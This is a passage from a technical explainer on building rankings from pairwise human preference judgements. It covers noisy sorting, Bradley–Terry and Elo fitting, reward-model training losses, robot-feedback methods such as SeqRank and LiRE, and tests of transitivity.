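However, each question in binary insertion depends on the previous answer, so several annotators cannot work on one list at the same time. Quicksort is easier to divide among annotators. It compares every output with one randomly chosen output, splits the outputs into a better group and a worse group, and repeats the process within each group. Annotators can make all the comparisons with the chosen output at the same time. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) counts calls to the model instead of comparisons when a language model is the judge. It finds that the sorting methods with the fewest comparisons can lose their advantage once developers send questions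 in batches and reuse stored answers.

### What a wrong answer costs

Sorting assumes transitivity. If the annotator in the example would have preferred C to B in a direct comparison, the preferences form a cycle, but the annotator never compares those two during sorting. The finished list always agrees with every answer, however careless the annotator was. The top output therefore has no losses, so one round of sorting never meets Ford's condition.

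A mistake can also place an output far from its correct rank. Suppose eight outputs are already in order and the ninth is better than all of them. The annotator compares it with the fourth and wrongly prefers the fourth. After that, the annotator compares it only with outputs ranked below the fourth, so the best output ends up fifth even if every later answer is correct.

If each judgement is right with probability 0.73, four in a row are all right only about 28% of the time (0.73⁴). The 0.73 is the rate at which OpenAI researchers agreed with each other when comparing summaries, and it probably understates their accuracy. Two people who are each right 84% of the time, and err independently, would agree 73% of the time. At 84% accuracy, four judgements in a row are all right about half the time.

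Mistakes between very different outputs distort a ranking the most, but they are also the least likely. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) proves a limit on this distortion for Quicksort. If each item's error is the number of places it ends up from its true position, the total error is at most twice the sum of the true distances, in places, between the items in each wrongly judged pair. Confusing two neighbours therefore adds at most two to the total, and confusing items ten places apart adds at most twenty.

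When answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the items are spread fairly evenly, the total error after one Quicksort grows in proportion to the number of items. Maystre and Grossglauser show that no method that compares each pair at most once can improve on that rate of growth. Comparing every pair once can still make the list more accurate, but by at most a constant factor.

### Repeating questions

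In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied rankings built from a single answer per pair, where each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. With high probability, the order that contradicts the fewest answers is close to the true one. The average item is misplaced by a roughly constant number of places, however many items there are, and the largest error grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. A long order is unlikely to match the true one exactly, though, because each pair of neighbours is compared directly only once, and that answer may be wrong.

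Recovering the exact ranking requires repeating comparisons, most simply by putting each sorting question to several people and following the majority. If each judgement is right 73% of the time, a majority of five is right 87% of the time, and the chance of four correct decisions in a row rises from 28% to 58%. But sorting nine outputs this way can take 105 judgements, nearly enough to compare all 36 pairs three times. When the list is short and judgements are unreliable, sorting can lose its advantage over comparing every pair.

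Stopping once the answer is clear reduces the number of votes needed. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a standard procedure that updates the probability that one item is better after each answer and stops when that probability is high enough. If each vote is correct 73% of the time, stopping when one output leads by three votes gives the right result about 95% of the time and takes around six votes on average. A fixed panel would need eleven members to match that accuracy.

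Gu and Xu also proved how many judgements are necessary and sufficient to sort a long list of n items almost certainly correctly when each answer is wrong with probability p:

(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p))) · n log₂ n

Here I(p) is the information in one answer, which is 1 bit when p is 0 and falls towards 0 as p approaches one half. The second term covers the judgements needed to make sure that neighbours are in the right order. Without errors, sorting takes about n log₂ n judgements. The formula gives 2.3 times as many if 90% of answers are right, 3.3 times as many at 84% and 7.8 times as many at 73%.

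These results assume that every pair is equally hard and that repeated judgments of the same pair are independent. But annotators find close pairs harder, and someone who lacks the expertise to spot an error will probably miss it again, so repeats should go to different people. If those people have different tastes, more votes will show only which output the majority prefers, not whether it is better by some other standard.

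Maystre and Grossglauser suggest a simpler method for when more comparisons can be collected. It sorts the items repeatedly, discards the resulting lists and fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the answers. They tested this on the preferences of 5,000 people, each of whom had ranked ten of 100 kinds of sushi. Repeated sorting produced better rankings than random pairs for the same number of comparisons. After one complete sort, which took slightly under 1,000 comparisons, it did as well as methods that calculated the most informative pair each time. Those methods needed several hours to choose 10,000 pairs, while sorting needed a fraction of a second.

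In a larger test with 6,120 animated images and simulated answers, choosing pairs at random took about twice as many comparisons as one of the sorting methods to reach the same accuracy.

### Choosing the next pair from the answers so far

A common adaptive rule is to compare the two outputs whose current scores are closest. It worked well in Maystre and Grossglauser's simulations, but on the sushi data its rankings got worse relative to the other methods as the number of comparisons grew. The rule kept selecting a few pairs that were nearly impossible to separate.

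In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) also favour close pairs, but they take into account how much is already known about each one. Suppose the estimated score difference lies between 0.5 and 3.5 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.6 for another. The first range is wider, but that pair's winner is already clear. Comparing the second pair again is more useful because either output could still be better. Zhao and Jun criticise two popular criteria from experimental design, D-optimality and G-optimality, because they depend only on the width of such ranges and not on whether the ranges include zero. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

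Their theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied, but some real pairs may well be. A developer who uses such a rule should probably limit the number of questions about any one pair, since knowing the order of two almost equal outputs may not be very useful.

Adaptive rules also make annotators wait for one another, although Zhao and Jun note that developers can choose questions in batches. Han and colleagues avoid the wait by choosing all the pairs before anyone answers. They calculate how the choice of pairs affects errors in a model trained with DPO, then favour pairs that should reduce the errors most important to its final performance. In their experiments, this produced better models than common selection rules with the same number of labels.

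### Building ranked lists for robot training

Two groups at Seoul National University have used pairwise answers to build ranked lists of robot behaviour. One group, Hwang, Lee and colleagues, introduced SeqRank in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The annotator compares each new clip of a robot with one they have already seen, which is the previous clip in the sequential version and the best clip so far in the root version. If a new clip beats the best one, the researchers infer that it also beats every clip the former best had beaten, directly or indirectly.

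Ordinary comparison uses two new clips for each judgement and yields one training pair. SeqRank yields more on average. As the number of clips grows, its yield approaches 1.39 pairs per judgement in the sequential version and 2 in the root version. With nine clips, the root version produces about twelve pairs from eight judgements.

Compared with ordinary pairs, the root version raised the average reward by 29.0% across five simulated movement tasks and the average success rate by 25.0% across six object-handling tasks. The sequential version raised them by 10.3% and 1.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the root version's gain in the movement tasks came from one task, with a walking four-legged robot, where results varied widely between runs. The simulated annotator also never made a mistake, so every inferred pair was correct.

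The evidence from people is encouraging but limited. Five participants trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 judgements, and the root version did 47.7% better than ordinary pairs. Thirty others adjusted partly trained robots. Participants' average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5 for the root version and 2.20 for ordinary pairs, and they said comparing each clip with their favourite was convenient.

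Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, went further and used binary insertion to build complete lists. Their method, LiRE, groups clips that the annotator calls equal. By default it uses 100 judgements on a list and then starts a new one, because each insertion takes more judgements as a list grows. It produced 11.3 training pairs per judgement, compared with 2.2 for SeqRank in the same tests. However, 500 judgements covered only about 237 different clips, whereas independent pairs would have covered 1,000.

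With 500 simulated judgements, robots trained with LiRE succeeded 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 61.8% for those trained with SeqRank. Both methods used Choi and colleagues' new formula for converting scores into probabilities, which also helped by itself. When independent pairs used the new formula too, switching to LiRE raised success at closing a box from 11.3% to 51.5%, but at turning a dial only from 77.3% to 79.1%. In a sweeping task, LiRE did slightly worse than independent pairs did with the original formula.

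Choi and colleagues think the lists help because each clip is ranked against several others, so the reward model can learn roughly how much better one clip is than another. This may also explain why training on every implied pair worked in LiRE, where several answers usually determine each clip's place, but often failed for Kompatscher and colleagues, whose pairs came from single judgements about whole groups.

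LiRE also coped better than independent pairs when the researchers reversed up to 30% of the simulated answers at random. That test didn't cover people whose preferences consistently form a cycle, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences remain a problem. In their only test with human answers, one of the researchers made 200 judgements per method, and the robots pressed a button successfully 90.7% of the time with LiRE, 74.1% with SeqRank and 43.3% with independent pairs.

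Later researchers have tried other ways to obtain lists. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that SeqRank and LiRE require control over which questions annotators get, so they cannot be applied to comparisons already collected. It instead ranks the comparisons themselves by how strong each preference seems, using signals such as response time. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), an AI model that can interpret images replaces the human annotator and judges robot scenes either in pairs or in groups. Showing a group at once removes the need to build a list question by question. However, *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) notes that performance guarantees in earlier theory did not improve with this richer feedback and could even get worse.

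## From pairwise judgements to an order: counting wins and fitting scores

Developers often start with existing judgements, many of some pairs and none of others, and need to calculate an order from them. Different calculations can give different orders from the same judgements.

Another example has four new outputs to one prompt, again labelled A to D. A beats B in 3 of 4 judgements, B beats C in 3 of 4, and D beats C in 4 of 5. Nobody has compared A with C, A with D or B with D.

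| Output | Judgements | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

### Counting wins

The simplest method ranks outputs by their number of wins. Here B and D tie for first with four each, and A comes third with three. But B appeared in eight judgements and A in only four. Dividing each output's wins by its number of judgements corrects for this and gives the order D, A, B, C.

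Win rates still don't account for the strength of the opponents. All of D's wins were against C, which also lost most of its judgements against B. A was compared with B, which is clearly better than C.

If every output meets every other equally often, the problem disappears, and win rates give the same order as the more elaborate method described next. Win rates are also quick to compute and require no theory of how people choose. However, as Fang and colleagues point out, counting methods ignore indirect comparisons, such as what A's wins over B imply about A and C.

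### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses those indirect comparisons. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each output i has a positive strength γᵢ, and its chance of beating output j is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An output with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times in four. Most machine learning papers work with scores instead, where the score sᵢ is the natural logarithm of the strength. The same formula then becomes

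P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The model is closely related to Thurstone's. Replacing his normal curve with a Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly lopsided bell shape, gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the formula as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models.

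Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The scale is therefore arbitrary. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so that each strength equals the odds of beating an average competitor. For the four outputs here, setting C's strength to 1 is simpler.

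### Finding the strengths

The usual fit makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the judgements are independent, their combined probability (the likelihood) is the product of their separate probabilities. For the example it is

[γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B)]³ · [γ_B/(γ_A + γ_B)] · [γ_B/(γ_B + γ_C)]³ · [γ_C/(γ_B + γ_C)] · [γ_D/(γ_C + γ_D)]⁴ · [γ_C/(γ_C + γ_D)]

In practice people maximise its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the log-likelihood is

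Σ wᵢⱼ · ln[γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)]

summed over all ordered pairs.

We can solve this example by hand because the comparisons form a chain. If C's strength is 1, then B's is 3, because B beat C three times as often as it lost to C. A beat B three times as often as it lost, so A's strength is 9. D beat C four times as often as it lost, so D's strength is 4. The order is now A, D, B, C, and A has moved above D.

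With these strengths, the 13 answers have a combined probability of about 0.00091. If all four outputs were equally strong, it would be 0.00012. Strengths of 9, 3, 1 and 4 give the highest possible probability, and only multiples of them give the same one.

Most datasets contain loops of comparisons that don't agree exactly, so there is no such shortcut. But the best fit always has a simple property: each output's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With nᵢⱼ for the number of judgements between i and j, and Wᵢ for the wins of i,

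Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ · γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)

For B, the fitted strengths predict 4 × 3/12 = 1 win against A and 4 × 3/4 = 3 wins against C, which makes the four it actually had. Zermelo rearranged this equation into a rule for improving a guess:

new γᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)]

1. Start with any positive strengths, for example 1 for every output.
2. Apply the rule to each output in turn, using the newest strengths of the others.
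3. Rescale the strengths, and repeat until they stop changing.

On the first pass, A's new strength is 3/(4/2) = 1.5. B's is then 4/(4/2.5 + 4/2) = 1.11, and so on. After rescaling to keep C at 1, the strengths develop like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 pass | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| After 2 passes | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| After 5 passes | 8.2 | 3.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
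| Final | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, shows that no pass lowers the likelihood. The strengths converge to the single best fit from any starting point, provided the answers meet Ford's condition from the previous section. The example meets it because each side won at least once in each of the three pairs.

Zermelo's rule can be slow on large datasets. Newman found a different rearrangement of the same equation that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster:

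new γᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ · γⱼ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)]

In the example, five passes bring A to 9.1 instead of 8.2. But the faster rule needs to update one output at a time, as Fang and colleagues describe. If a program updates them all at once, the strengths may never settle when the outputs nearly divide into two groups with comparisons only between the groups. The outputs in the example divide in exactly this way, with A and C in one group and B and D in the other.

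### Why A moves above D

Nobody compared A with D, but the fitted model can estimate A's chance of winning by multiplying odds. A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1, and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, so A's odds of beating C are 9 to 1. D's odds of beating C are 4 to 1, so A's odds of beating D are 9 to 4, which is a 9/(9 + 4), or 69%, chance of winning.

Thurstone's normal curve also gives A a 69% chance, so the result depends little on the shape of the curve. The important assumption is that a single number describes how well an output does against every opponent. Suppose B usually beats C because C is rude, while D usually beats C because C contains a factual error. A might then beat B by being even more polite, which would show nothing about how A compares with D on accuracy.

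These answers cannot test the assumption. As Fang and colleagues explain, n outputs have n(n − 1)/2 separate winning probabilities, but the model describes them all with n − 1 free numbers. Four outputs have six probabilities and three free numbers. Because annotators judged only three pairs, connected in a chain, the model can match almost any three win rates exactly, so its perfect fit here is no evidence that it is right. Comparing A with D directly would test the model, because the result could differ from its prediction.

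Even if the assumption is correct, 13 answers are too few to put A above D with any confidence. If A had won two of its four judgements against B instead of three, its strength would be 3 and D would come first. The usual 95% range for A's chance of beating D runs from about 4% to 99%. The best fit with A and D equally strong makes the recorded answers only about 8% less probable. A developer who needs to know which of the two is better should ask annotators to compare them directly rather than rely on the fitted scores.

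If D had won all five judgements against C, the answers would not meet Ford's condition, and D would rank first with infinite strength. Newman avoids this by assuming in advance that an output's chance of beating an average competitor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each output one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. With the original 13 answers, the order stays A, D, B, C, but A's predicted chance of beating D falls from 69% to 58%, which seems more sensible given so little evidence.

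### The order that contradicts the fewest judgements

A developer can also look for an order directly, without fitting scores. The Kemeny order, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, is the one that contradicts the fewest judgements.

In the example, putting A above B, B above C, and D above C contradicts one judgement each. Every order contradicts at least three judgements in total, and three orders contradict exactly three: D, A, B, C; A, D, B, C; and A, B, D, C. The Kemeny method therefore puts D above C but doesn't determine where D ranks relative to A and B. The Bradley–Terry model gives D a definite place only because it treats win rates as measures of distance.

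The Kemeny order is the most probable true order if every judgement has the same chance of being right, however close the two outputs are. This assumption is less realistic than Bradley–Terry's, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. The Kemeny order is also hard to compute for long lists. Ten outputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and no known method is both exact and fast for every large dataset.

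### Elo: updating after each judgement

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed a rating system simple enough for chess players to update with a pocket calculator. Before each game, the two ratings give player i an expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

After the game, the rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + step size × (result − E)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Chess federations call the step size the K-factor.

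The formula for E is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds. On this scale, the fitted strengths in the example put A 382 points above C, D 241 points above C and B 191 points above C. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) notes that Bradley–Terry and Elo have mathematically equivalent prediction rules, although people have traditionally used Bradley–Terry to estimate a ranking and Elo to update ratings and predict results.

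Elo's update also approximately fits the Bradley–Terry model. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) interprets it as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. After each result, the update moves both ratings a little in the direction that makes that result more probable. The paper proves that Elo estimates the model's true strengths about as quickly as the best known methods.

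However, the ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose two players start at 1000, the step size is 32, and they play each other twice, winning one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. The player on 984 has an expected result of 0.454 in the second game, so winning it earns 32 × (1 − 0.454) ≈ 17.5 points. The later winner finishes ahead, at about 1001.5 to 998.5, although their records are identical.

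In the four-output example, the order of the judgements can decide which output comes first:

| Calculation from the same 13 judgements | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo: A–B, then B–C, then D–C, with the weaker output's one win last in each pair | 1024 | 1004 | 943 | 1030 |
| Elo: B–C, then A–B with B's one win first, then D–C, with C's one win last in each of its pairs | 1036 | 988 | 946 | 1030 |
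| Bradley–Terry fit, with the average set to 1000 | 1178 | 988 | 797 | 1037 |

D leads in the first row and A in the second. The ratings in both rows are much closer together than the fitted scores, because 13 updates are too few to move them far from their starting value of 1000. Going through the answers many times with smaller and smaller steps would bring the ratings to the Bradley–Terry result.

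Another remedy is to shuffle the results repeatedly and average the final ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested how shuffling affects ratings, using 1,000 results between two language models in up to 10,000 different orders. Averaging removes the effect of any particular order, but in a small dataset the ratings still depend on the starting values.

Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players because their skill changes, and games from ten years ago may not reflect how well they would play today. But a written answer does not get better or worse while people judge it, so there is no reason for later votes to count more than earlier ones. For fixed outputs, it is better to fit scores to all the judgements together.

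Whole AI models are a less clear case. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a public leaderboard's switch from Elo to a Bradley–Terry fit, which gave significantly more stable ratings. The fit assumes each model's performance is fixed, but *Chatbot Arena* warns that companies may change the models behind their services without notice.

### Ties, degrees of preference and screen position

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does when it ranks language models. If one annotator compared A with D in the example and called them equal, A's predicted chance of beating D would fall from 69% to 60%.

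Counting a tie as half a win for each output assumes that the two are equally good, but people may also choose a tie because both are terrible or because the question is too easy to separate them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this assumption on votes between language models by skipping the rating update after every draw. In a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each vote, skipping draws made predictions 1.1% more accurate on average, while skipping votes at random made them 0.1% less accurate. The gain is small, but it suggests that draws carry little information about which model is stronger.

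Statisticians have also extended the model to predict how often ties occur. Hunter describes two versions, each with one extra number, θ (theta). In Rao and Kupper's version, the judge estimates the difference between two scores with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than ln θ in either direction:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + θγⱼ), where θ > 1

In Davidson's version, the probabilities that i wins, that j wins and that they tie are in the ratio γᵢ : γⱼ : θ√(γᵢγⱼ). With θ = 1 and the strengths from the example, A would beat D 47% of the time, lose to it 21% of the time and tie with it 32% of the time. Against the much weaker C, A would tie only 23% of the time. The developer estimates θ and the strengths together from the data.

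Another parameter can correct for where outputs appear on the screen. Sports statisticians account for home advantage by multiplying the home team's strength by a number, θ. A developer could do the same for the output on the left, so that the fit separates an output's quality from the advantage of its position. This works only if the record shows where each output appeared.

Degrees of preference need a formula for more than two answers. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) describes a generalised Bradley–Terry model in which an answer is a number r, for example from −2 for "B much better" to 2 for "A much better". The probability of each answer is proportional to

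f(r) · e^(r(s_A − s_B))

where f(r) describes how often people would give that answer if the two outputs had equal scores. A larger gap between the scores makes strong preferences more likely. The developer has to decide in advance whether "much better" should count as twice "slightly better" or some other multiple, and annotators may not use the words that way.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model uses the same likelihood as the Bradley–Terry fit, but a neural network supplies the scores. Instead of a separate strength for each output, there is one function, r(x, y), for every prompt x and output y. For each judgement, the training loss is

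loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))]

The expression inside the square brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice, so minimising the total loss maximises the likelihood. If the network scores the chosen output at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.4, the predicted probability of the choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other output, the loss would be 1.17.

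Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen output's score and lowering the rejected one's. It pushes the scores in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability of the choice, just as Elo updates ratings after a win, so more surprising results have a larger effect. But Elo changes only the two players' ratings, while each training step changes weights that the network uses to score every output.

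Developers put the judged pairs straight into the loss, so they don't need to rank individual outputs before training. A ranking is produced only when someone runs the trained network on a set of outputs and sorts them by score. The network can score outputs whether or not annotators have compared them.

Fitting a separate score to each output would be useless for the data that developers typically collect. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that each output usually appears in only one comparison. Every chosen output is then unbeaten, so its fitted strength would be infinite, and comparisons for different prompts would not connect with each other. By contrast, on a leaderboard cited in the paper, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model.

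A network avoids the problem because it can apply what it learns to new outputs. If annotators prefer answers with working code on thousands of prompts, the network can give a high score to a new answer with working code. The generalised model with separate scores described above gives a score of exactly zero to any output that nobody has compared. With a network, however, the order of new outputs depends on whether it has learned the right features, as well as on the annotators' judgements.

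Comparing only outputs to the same prompt also doesn't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt would not change any of the losses, so a score of 3 on a cooking question and 2 on a physics question need not mean that the cooking answer is better.

Christiano and colleagues used this loss for their video clips, scoring each clip by summing the predicted rewards at each moment. When people called two clips equally good, the researchers assigned half the preference to each, which makes the loss lowest when the scores are equal. The researchers left out pairs that people said they could not compare. If a developer merged these two answers into one "tie" button, the network would be trained to treat clips that people couldn't compare as equally good.

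Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to allow for careless answers. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing a far worse clip approaches zero as the gap in scores grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits how much one slip on an easy pair can affect the network.

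### Does a reward model need Bradley–Terry at all?

Sun and colleagues argue that if a developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several outputs, a score gap of 2 doesn't have to correspond to an 88% chance of winning. The scores only have to put the outputs in the right order, which they call order consistency. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as doubling all the scores, leaves the choice unchanged. Bradley–Terry is not the only way to learn scores with this property.

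Their alternative is to split up each pair, label the chosen output a winner and the rejected one a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The classifier's confidence that an output is a winner serves as the output's score. Because the classifier does not have to process outputs in pairs, developers can use standard classification software, including methods based on decision trees.

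The classifier has the same weakness as a win rate, because it does not account for the opponent. If it could learn a separate score for each of the four outputs in the example, it would rank them D, A, B, C, as their win rates do. Strong and weak opponents should roughly balance out with random pairs and many thousands of outputs, but they might not if one of the adaptive rules from the previous section selects the pairs.

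Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models' responses to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models stood in for human annotators, with errors added to their judgements. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 outputs, and the simulated annotator scored the result. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors became more common, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

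Human labels probably contain more errors than that, since the earlier estimate for OpenAI researchers comparing summaries was 84% accuracy, so the classifier looks like the safer choice. But the comparison may not carry over to people, whose disagreements often reflect different tastes rather than random slips. Bradley–Terry did worse than the classifier at higher error rates even though the simulated annotators' errors followed its own logistic formula. Having the right formula for how people choose evidently does not guarantee the best reward model from a limited amount of noisy data.

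In the same experiments, comparing outputs to different prompts worked better than comparing outputs to the same prompt, especially when the outputs to each prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety within the pairs. However, a simulated annotator can easily compare the scores of a recipe and a physics explanation, while a person might have no idea how to choose between them.

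Order consistency is also not enough when a reward model is used for reinforcement learning, which tries to raise the average score, because averages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose one language model always writes answers that score 6, while another writes answers that score 1 half the time and 10 the other half. The first model has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. Squaring the scores keeps every answer in the same order, but now the second model has the higher average, 50.5 against 36.

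## Checking the assumption that preferences are transitive

Sorting and score fitting produce a ranking even when the judgements contain cycles, so a ranking is not evidence that people's preferences are transitive. To check this, a developer has to look for cycles in the judgements themselves. Counting cycles doesn't show what caused them, because careless answers, competing qualities and differences between people can all produce them.

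### How much transitivity each method needs

The earlier definition of transitivity applies to single answers. People don't always repeat their answers, so statisticians also define transitivity for probabilities. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, uses one of the least demanding versions. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate at which A beats C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry have this stronger property.

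Bradley–Terry requires more still. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that its scores can match a set of win rates exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. This is the rule used earlier to predict a missing comparison by multiplying odds. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time:

| Property | How often A must beat C | What it justifies |
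|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Sorting, if each question gets enough answers for the majority to be clear |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 75% | Ranking by win rate, if every pair gets equally many judgements |
| Bradley–Terry | Exactly 90% | Predicting comparisons that nobody made, and ranking from an uneven selection of pairs |

The exact figure in the last row depends on the curve that turns score differences into win rates. Thurstone's normal curve would give 91%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the general family of models, linear stochastic transitivity, which allows any increasing curve but still gives each item a single score.

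An example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that win rates and fitted scores can misorder outputs even when preferences are weakly transitive. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. A should rank first because most people prefer it to both B and C, but B has the higher average win rate (64% against A's 60%), and Bradley–Terry also ranks B first. The paper suggests that limited attention could produce such numbers. People may easily notice C's flaws when comparing it with B but miss them when comparing it with A, so a win rate partly reflects how visible a difference is.

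Bradley–Terry also assumes that A's odds against B don't depend on which other outputs are available. The decoy effect breaks this assumption even when every preference is transitive. The effect matters most when a developer takes pairs from a ranked list and treats them as if people had judged each pair separately from the other outputs.

### Cycles that come from chance

Suppose A, B and C have true Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and someone judges each pair once. A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.881. Two sets of answers form a cycle:

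- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 ≈ 0.064
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 ≈ 0.064

So 12.7% of such triples contain a cycle even though the outputs have a consistent order. If the three outputs are equally good, each answer is a coin toss and 25% of triples contain a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

Under Bradley–Terry, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, whatever the scores, so a dataset whose cycles run mostly in one direction would be evidence against the model. The overall rate of cycles is less informative, because independent answers that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity can produce any rate up to 25%.

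People are inconsistent enough to produce cycles even when their preferences are transitive. In the study of chatbot replies described earlier, people repeated 68.0% of their choices after three days. We would expect that rate if each answer matched the person's usual preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Someone with transitive preferences who was that reliable on all three pairs would produce a cycle in 16% of triples.

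In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised a test for one person who has judged every pair of K items once. If item i won wᵢ times, the number of cyclic triples is

d = K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all triples. The second counts those in which one item beats both others, which is true of every triple without a cycle.

If five outputs have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, they form ten triples. In 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of these, one output beats the other two, so the remaining two triples are cyclic. Five items can have at most five cyclic triples, which gives a coefficient of consistency of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. This is only slightly better than chance. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce 2.5 cyclic triples on average, and 47% of the 1,024 possible sets of answers have two or fewer.

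Even a perfect order appears in 12% of the 1,024 possible sets of judgements, so judging five outputs cannot convincingly rule out guessing by the annotator. With six outputs, the figure falls to 2.2%. The output with four wins beat all the others, so both cycles lie among the remaining four and don't cast doubt on which output is best.

Many tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it. Toyoda warns that finding none doesn't show that preferences are transitive, since there may be too few judgements. Toyoda's test starts from the opposite assumption, that weak stochastic transitivity fails. By its formula, if the better output wins 60% of the judgements in each of three pairs, the developer needs just over 100 judgements of each pair to reject that assumption at the usual 5% level. Sun and colleagues noted, however, that most outputs in typical training data appear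 in only one comparison.

### One person weighing several qualities

Some cycles may reflect a person's real preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute cycles to people judging different pairs by different qualities. Suppose A is the best written of three answers but the least accurate, C is the most accurate but the worst written, and B is in between on both. An annotator who overlooks small differences in accuracy prefers A to B and B to C because of the writing. The gap in accuracy between A and C is too large to overlook, so the annotator prefers C to A.

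The psychologist Amos Tversky built the same pattern into gambles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Across five gambles, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose by 1/24 at each step. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Over many repetitions, most of the eight people in the main experiment tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. Tversky had selected these eight from 18 volunteers because a first session suggested they might behave this way, so the experiment is poor evidence that such cycles are common, though it is still good evidence that they can happen.

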